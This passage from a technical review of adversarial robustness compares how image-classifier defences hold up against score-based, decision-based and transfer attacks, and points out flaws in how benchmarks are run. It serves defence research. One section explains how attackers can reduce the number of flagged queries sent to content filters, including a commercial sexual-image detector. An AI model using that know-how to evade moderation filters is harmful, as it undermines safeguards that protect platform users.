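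| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks on all the data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks on separate, similar parts, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three networks on separate, uneven parts, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The tuned single network did at least as well against each attack as the network trained with the best learning rate for that attack in the earlier table. The two goals therefore conflict less than they appear to when only one setting changes at a time, though picking the best of 100 combinations slightly inflates the result.

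Adversarial training resisted both attacks better than every tuned version did, and its ordinary accuracy was at most four points lower than theirs. Tuning takes less compute. The tuned networks trained for an average of 41 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 186, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per network.

The transfer figures also depend on the attacker not adapting. All ten surrogates used the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. A defender who trains at 0.0001 has a network unlike any of them, but an attacker who suspected a low learning rate could train surrogates at 0.0001 too. Until somebody runs that test, it is unclear how much of the 48% would remain.

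### Does smoothness explain the difference?

Zimmer and Karame explain both effects by smoothness, or how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the picture changes. They measure it by the largest curvature $\sigma$ of the loss, which is small for a smooth network. Training with a high learning rate tends to produce parameters that can be adjusted slightly with little effect on the loss, and such networks also tend to be smooth with respect to the picture. In their measurements on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, networks trained with a lower learning rate had higher curvature.

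For query attacks, they use an earlier result on the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss by an amount $c$, enough to change the label. If $g$ is the gradient at the original picture, then

$$\|\delta\| \ \ge\ \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

If $c = 1$ and the gradient has length 2, a curvature of 0.4 means the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.4. With a curvature of 1.6, this guaranteed minimum falls to 0.1, because the loss may curve upwards and reach the required level sooner. This fits the Square results, although a lower guaranteed minimum doesn't prove that the attacker will find a smaller perturbation.

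The argument for transfer is less convincing. Zimmer and Karame give an upper bound on the chance that an example transfers, and say that it falls as the target becomes less smooth. The target's part of that bound is

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\epsilon^2},$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss it gives any wrong label, $B$ limits the length of its gradient and $S$ is the highest cosine between its gradient and the surrogate's. The curvature $\sigma$ appears with a minus sign in the denominator, so a less smooth target has a higher bound. Taken alone, the formula favours smooth networks, and TRS, whose theory supplied the original version of this bound, tries to make its members smoother for that reason.

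The cosine $S$ is the term that could lower the bound. Zimmer and Karame found that the typical cosine between target and surrogate was about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to zero at the lowest ones. The better explanation of the transfer results therefore seems to be that a network trained at a very low rate has gradients that point in a different direction from the surrogate's. But they measured the cosine against a surrogate trained at a rate of 0.1, so the measurement doesn't rule out good transfer between two networks both trained at a low rate.

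### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. During training, their network picks a class at random, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time uniformly among all classes, to keep exploring. It receives a reward of 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise, and training raises the probability of rewarded choices.

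This method amounts to ordinary training that skips pictures at random, most often the hard ones. Because a wrong pick earns no reward, the network changes only after a right pick, and then exactly as it would under the standard cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, the chance of a right pick is $0.5\,p_y + 0.05$, where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the correct class. Training takes 2,000 epochs instead of 100.

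The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a six-layer convolutional network. PGD used an $\ell_2$ budget of 7. APGD-CE is the part of AutoAttack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with automatic step sizes. The transferred examples came from the ordinary network, so they are a white-box attack in the first row, where that network is the target.

| Training | No attack | PGD | APGD-CE | Square | Transfer |
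|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.74% | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.60% | 5.81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.50% | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% | 8.29% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial examples | 90.11% | 4.96% | 24.87% | 19.55% | 9.53% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial examples | 87.63% | 48.63% | 36.27% | 32.41% | 30.88% |

Plain reinforcement learning raises accuracy under PGD by 51 points and under the other attacks by at most 2.5. The large gain under PGD is due to gradient masking, since transferred examples fool the network far more often than PGD does with full access to it. Zou and colleagues reach the same conclusion and measured the gradients during attacks. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the one trained with reinforcement learning, where they were also about a sixth as long, so the attack's steps partly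 reversed each other. When PGD used only the signs of the gradient, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the accuracy advantage shrank from 51 points to 2.4.

The PGD test also seems to have been weak. An $\ell_2$ budget of 7 is enough to change every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 32 brightness steps, yet an undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy. The PGD attack most likely got stuck, because in the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, Square fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every picture with perturbations no longer than 2.77. Zou and colleagues instead attribute the 46.08% to the architecture.

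Zou and colleagues did not run a label-only attack. Since reinforcement learning left accuracy under Square and transfer attacks almost unchanged, it probably barely moved the decision boundary, so a label-only attack should be about as easy as before.

In the last row of the table, the gains from combining reinforcement learning with adversarial examples extend to Square and transfer attacks, where hidden gradients can't account for them. Zou and colleagues attribute the gains to two layers of defence, one that confuses the gradient and one that moves the decision boundary. However, they compared against a mild form of adversarial training, which used single-step examples and a budget of only 3/255. It left the ordinary network with 19.55% accuracy under Square, while adversarially trained networks in other studies kept about 67%. The version with reinforcement learning was also trained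 for 20 times as many epochs, and therefore on far more adversarial examples. The obvious comparison would be an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples for the same 2,000 epochs.

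## Measuring defences against all three attacks

The choice of attack can decide which of two defences looks better, as it did with Zimmer and Karame's learning rates. They also tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from each picture before it reaches the network. Based on the differences they report, a JPEG-protected network has 85% ordinary accuracy, 35% accuracy under transfer and 30% under Square, compared with 95%, 0% and 26% for the default network. Testing only the transfer attack would make JPEG look like a useful defence, even though it adds just four percentage points under Square.

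### Benchmarks with more than one attack

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested eight CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks against white-box, transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks. One network in each group was undefended. The other fourteen used adversarial training, certified training, ensembles, random changes to the input or simple processing such as JPEG compression. The benchmark ran every type of attack on them, including types that a defence's designers had never claimed to stop.

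The benchmark plots accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of steps or queries, rather than reporting a single success rate. The ranking of two defences could change as either number grew, so a test at one setting can't establish which is better. Adversarially trained networks were the most robust overall, even against kinds of perturbation they had not trained on. Randomised defences generally did well against query attacks, but this result may be out of date. The benchmark's decision-based attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, are older than RayS, which handles random noise much better than most label-only methods.

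Defences also differ widely in accuracy before any attack. On ImageNet, the undefended Inception-v3 classified 78.0% of unattacked pictures correctly and the JPEG version 77.3%, but one of the adversarially trained networks classified only 49.0% correctly, so its accuracy under attack can't exceed 49%.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) compares nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The attacker trains a surrogate model and runs six white-box attacks on it. An adaptive attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training pictures and relabels them by querying the target before training the surrogate. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

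The paper doesn't compare the three types of attack, because its pure and adaptive attackers both transfer examples from a surrogate. It leaves out attacks that only query the target, arguing that gradient masking can neutralise score-based attacks and that randomness can disrupt decision-based ones. RayS has since weakened the argument about randomness.

Zheng and colleagues tested adversarial training and input noise against decision-based and score-based attacks. They ran targeted attacks on ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries per picture. Among the decision-based attacks, Opt and Sign-OPT often failed on every picture, three other gradient-estimation methods succeeded on about 40%, and Sign Flip and RayS succeeded on more than 70% against every defence tested. Among the score-based attacks, the surrogate-guided MCG did best, with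 a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended network.

Adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate but hardly changed the number of queries per success. Input noise left the success rate close to its undefended level but made attackers use more queries. Noise therefore looks like the weaker defence with a limit of 100,000 queries, but could look like the stronger one with a limit of a few thousand.

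One of the adversarially trained networks in this comparison was trained against perturbations of only 1/255, about an eighth of the test budget, so its result is weak evidence of how well adversarial training works at the right strength. The RayS figure also conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' tests, where targeted RayS never succeeded on ImageNet within 5,000 queries, even with a perturbation budget of 0.2. The different starting picture and much higher query limit in this comparison may explain the gap.

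Zheng and colleagues also tested AAA, but only against score-based attacks. They found that it sharply reduced the attacks' success rates and recommended it as a lightweight defence. Against decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label, it would have done no better than the undefended network.

### How a weak attack reorders defences

The ranking can change even within one type of attack. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests five defences against transfer attacks only. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture. HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove perturbations, and DiffPure removes them with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images. The table gives attack success rates for examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, so lower rates mean a better defence.

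| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 43.1% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 41.3% |

HGD is the best of the five under I-FGSM and the second worst under GRA. Adversarial training's high figure against the weakest attack, 39.7%, is probably mostly ordinary error, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong label, including mistakes the model would make without an attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Zheng and colleagues' collection misclassified 36% of unattacked ImageNet pictures.

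The result of a transfer test depends on the surrogate as well as the attack method. Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples on three ordinary networks and on adversarially trained versions of them. Examples generally transferred very poorly between the two groups. With one common attack, the best surrogate for the robust ResNet-50 was a robust ConvNeXt, not the ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the target. A test that uses only ordinary surrogates, like the one in the table, therefore overstates how well adversarial training works. Sitawarin and colleagues included robust surrogates among their 24, which makes their figure of 68.8% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 more believable.

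Many tests also stop the attack too early. Suya and colleagues found that most researchers run untargeted transfer attacks for ten steps on the surrogate, a number with no particular justification. In their targeted tests, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. It still took less time than a rival method needed for 40 steps. They recommend comparing attacks by computing time and running each one until its success on the target levels off.

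An attacker can't tell from the surrogate when success on the target will peak. Success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogate's loss kept growing. A tester with access to the target can at least report success on it after each step.

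### Other unfair comparisons

Results under different norms can't be compared directly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran HopSkipJump against an undefended ResNet-50 under two norms in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The attack took a median of 1,752 queries to reach a median $\ell_2$ distance of 10, and 3,591 to reach an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 12, so the $\ell_2$ attack needed about half as many queries even though it had to find a shorter perturbation. If one paper tests its defence under $\ell_\infty$ and another under $\ell_2$, the norm alone could account for a twofold difference in the number of queries.

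A low query limit can make any defence look good against decision-based attacks. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks but 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would have failed on every picture with the lower limit. Even an undefended network would then have looked safe. A defence paper should therefore run the attack on the undefended network first, because if it fails there too, the test can't measure the defence.

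Attackers being compared also need equal knowledge. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, a score-based attack guided by four surrogate models, compared it with a Square attacker who had none. ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7% of pictures with an average of 1,242 queries. With the same surrogates, Suya and colleagues' combination of transferred examples and Square averaged 117 queries. A defence tested only against ODS-RGF would have faced an attack that needed about ten times as many queries as the combination.

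Testing with attacks that aren't adapted to the defence can also reverse a ranking. AAA-linear did better than AAA-sine against the standard Square attack, but worse once Fu and colleagues let the attacker reverse its search direction.

Averaging queries over successful attacks hides the effect of a defence that stops the harder ones. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Square needed 74 queries on average against the undefended ImageNet network and only 14 against the widest random scaling, which seems to say that the defence made the attack five times cheaper. But the attack succeeded on every undefended picture and on just 48.5% of the defended ones. If each failure used the full 10,000 queries, the attacker spent

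$$\frac{0.485 \times 14 + 0.515 \times 10{,}000}{0.485} \approx 10{,}600$$

queries per success. That figure suits an attacker who needs particular pictures to work. One who doesn't care which pictures succeed could give up on each after 100 queries and pay far less.

### When some queries cost more than others

Query counts treat every query as equally expensive. A social network that screens uploads for forbidden pictures may ignore a thousand holiday photographs, but suspend an account after a few uploads that its filter recognises as forbidden. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the classifier gives it the label that the attacker is trying to avoid. They write the cost of an attack as

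$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. Flagging here depends only on the label, unlike in Blacklight.

The table gives the median number of queries that decision-based attacks needed against the ResNet-50. The original class of each picture stood in for forbidden content.

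| Attack | Median distance reached | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | $\ell_2$, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$, 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

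The Boundary Attack uses fewer than half as many queries as Opt, but more than three quarters as many flagged queries. Its advantage shrinks as flagged queries count for more.

Attackers can also redesign the search to trigger fewer flags. Suppose an attacker has to find the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between a misclassified picture and the original. A binary search takes about ten queries, about half of which are flagged. The attacker could instead start from the misclassified picture and move towards the original in a thousand small steps. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker could take large steps until the first flag, then go back one large step and continue in small ones. This takes about 63 queries at most, with two flags.

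If a flag counts as much as $r$ ordinary queries, binary search totals $10 + 5r$, the single walk $1{,}000 + r$, and the two-stage walk $63 + 2r$. Binary search has the lowest total when $r$ is below about 18, the two-stage walk when $r$ is between about 18 and about 940, and the single walk when $r$ is higher.

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into existing attacks. On three tasks, their version of RayS reached a median distance of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as ordinary RayS. It needed two to three times as many queries in total. On a commercial detector of sexual images, it reached 32/255 with 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for ordinary RayS. The larger perturbation is probably due to rounding, because the detector accepts only ordinary image files and RayS can't register an improvement smaller than one brightness step.

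The trade-off is much worse for HopSkipJump under $\ell_2$, where the new version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the unflagged queries can make up most of the attack's cost. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues, by contrast, that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

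Flags can be counted the same way for the other two types of attack, although Debenedetti and colleagues study only decision-based ones. An untargeted Square attack starts from the original picture and stops at the first wrong label. If any other label counts as harmless, the filter flags every query except the last, so a run of 74 queries produces 73 flags. A transfer attacker submits one finished picture and triggers a flag only if the attack fails. At a success rate of 60%, transfer attacks produce two flags for every three successes. The transfer column of a robustness table may therefore matter most for a content filter, even where a query attack has a higher success rate.

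### An attacker who can use all three

If a classifier labels ten pictures correctly and each type of attack breaks some of them, the attacks' separate success rates don't show how many pictures would survive an attacker who tries all three.

| Attack | Pictures broken | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Decision-based | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Transfer | 6, 7, 8 | 70% |
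| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The worst single attack leaves 60% accuracy. An attacker who may use all three breaks every picture except 9 and 10, which leaves 20%.

Three separate accuracies only narrow this figure to a range. Let $A_0$ be the ordinary accuracy and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ the accuracies under the three attacks. If pictures that were already wrong stay wrong, the accuracy against an attacker who can use all of them satisfies

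$$A_1 + A_2 + A_3 - 2A_0 \ \le\ A_{\text{worst}} \ \le\ \min(A_1, A_2, A_3).$$

The upper limit applies when the strongest attack breaks every picture that the others break. The lower limit applies when no two attacks break the same picture. In the example, the limits are 0% and 60%, and the true figure is 20% because the attacks overlap at pictures 3 and 6.

If an attacker uses two attacks, the lower limit on a defence's accuracy is $A_1 + A_2 - A_0$, where $A_0$ is its ordinary accuracy and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are its accuracies under each attack alone. Sitawarin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 85.3% ordinary accuracy, 68.8% under the strongest transfer attack and 67.3% under Square. Its accuracy against someone who used both would therefore be between 51% and 67%. PubDef, with 88.6% under transfer and 8.8% under Square, would keep between 1% and 9%. Accuracy could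 be lower still in practice, because each transfer figure comes from the single strongest of 264 attacks and a real attacker could try several.

Zimmer and Karame tuned their training settings to raise the lower of the two accuracies, which corresponds to the 60% in the example rather than the 20%. Against an attacker who used both attacks, their tuned single network's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Publishing which pictures each attack caused the network to misclassify would show where in that range it falls, without new experiments.

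The per-picture figure assumes that the attacker can see whether each attempt worked. An attacker who must submit a single picture without feedback can't pick the right attack for it, so the 20% would be too pessimistic. With query access, the attacker can start with transferred examples and move on to attacks that need more queries, but all the attempts must share one query budget. Repeated attempts against a random defence eventually produce a wrong label by luck, so the tester should fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every defence.

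### Results by defence and attack

In the table below, "measured" means that at least one of the studies discussed ran that type of attack on the defence, "derived" means that the result follows from how the defence works, and "untested" means that these studies provide neither kind of result. Percentages are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise. They come from different tests, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

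| Defence | Score-based attacks | Decision-based attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed changes to scores (AAA, DLD, GCD) | Measured: strong against ordinary Square; AAA much weaker against reversal | Measured for AAA, derived for DLD and GCD: no protection | Derived: no protection |
| Random logit scaling | Measured: Square's success rate falls from 100% to 43%, but rises again with repeated queries | Derived: no protection | Derived: no protection |
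| Rounded scores | Derived: slows the start of an attack | Derived: no protection | Derived: no protection |
| Random noise on the input or features | Measured: helps, but averaging removes much of the gain | Measured: stops most HopSkipJump attacks, but few RayS attacks | Derived: helps only for examples close to the boundary |
| Query detection | Measured: catches most standard attacks; varied queries can evade it | Measured: similar, but very short attacks may finish first | Derived: no protection against a single submission |
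| Adversarial training | Measured: 67% | Measured: attacker needs a perturbation over five times as large | Measured: 69% |
| PubDef | Measured: 9% | Measured: attacker needs a perturbation 1.7 times as large | Measured: 89% |
| Diverse ensembles without adversarial training (TRS, DVERGE) | Measured for TRS: 24% | Untested | Measured: 30% to 33% |
| Very low learning rate | Measured: 13%, worse than the default 26% | Untested | Measured: 48%, against surrogates with default settings |
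| Reinforcement learning alone | Measured: almost no gain | Untested | Measured: almost no gain |
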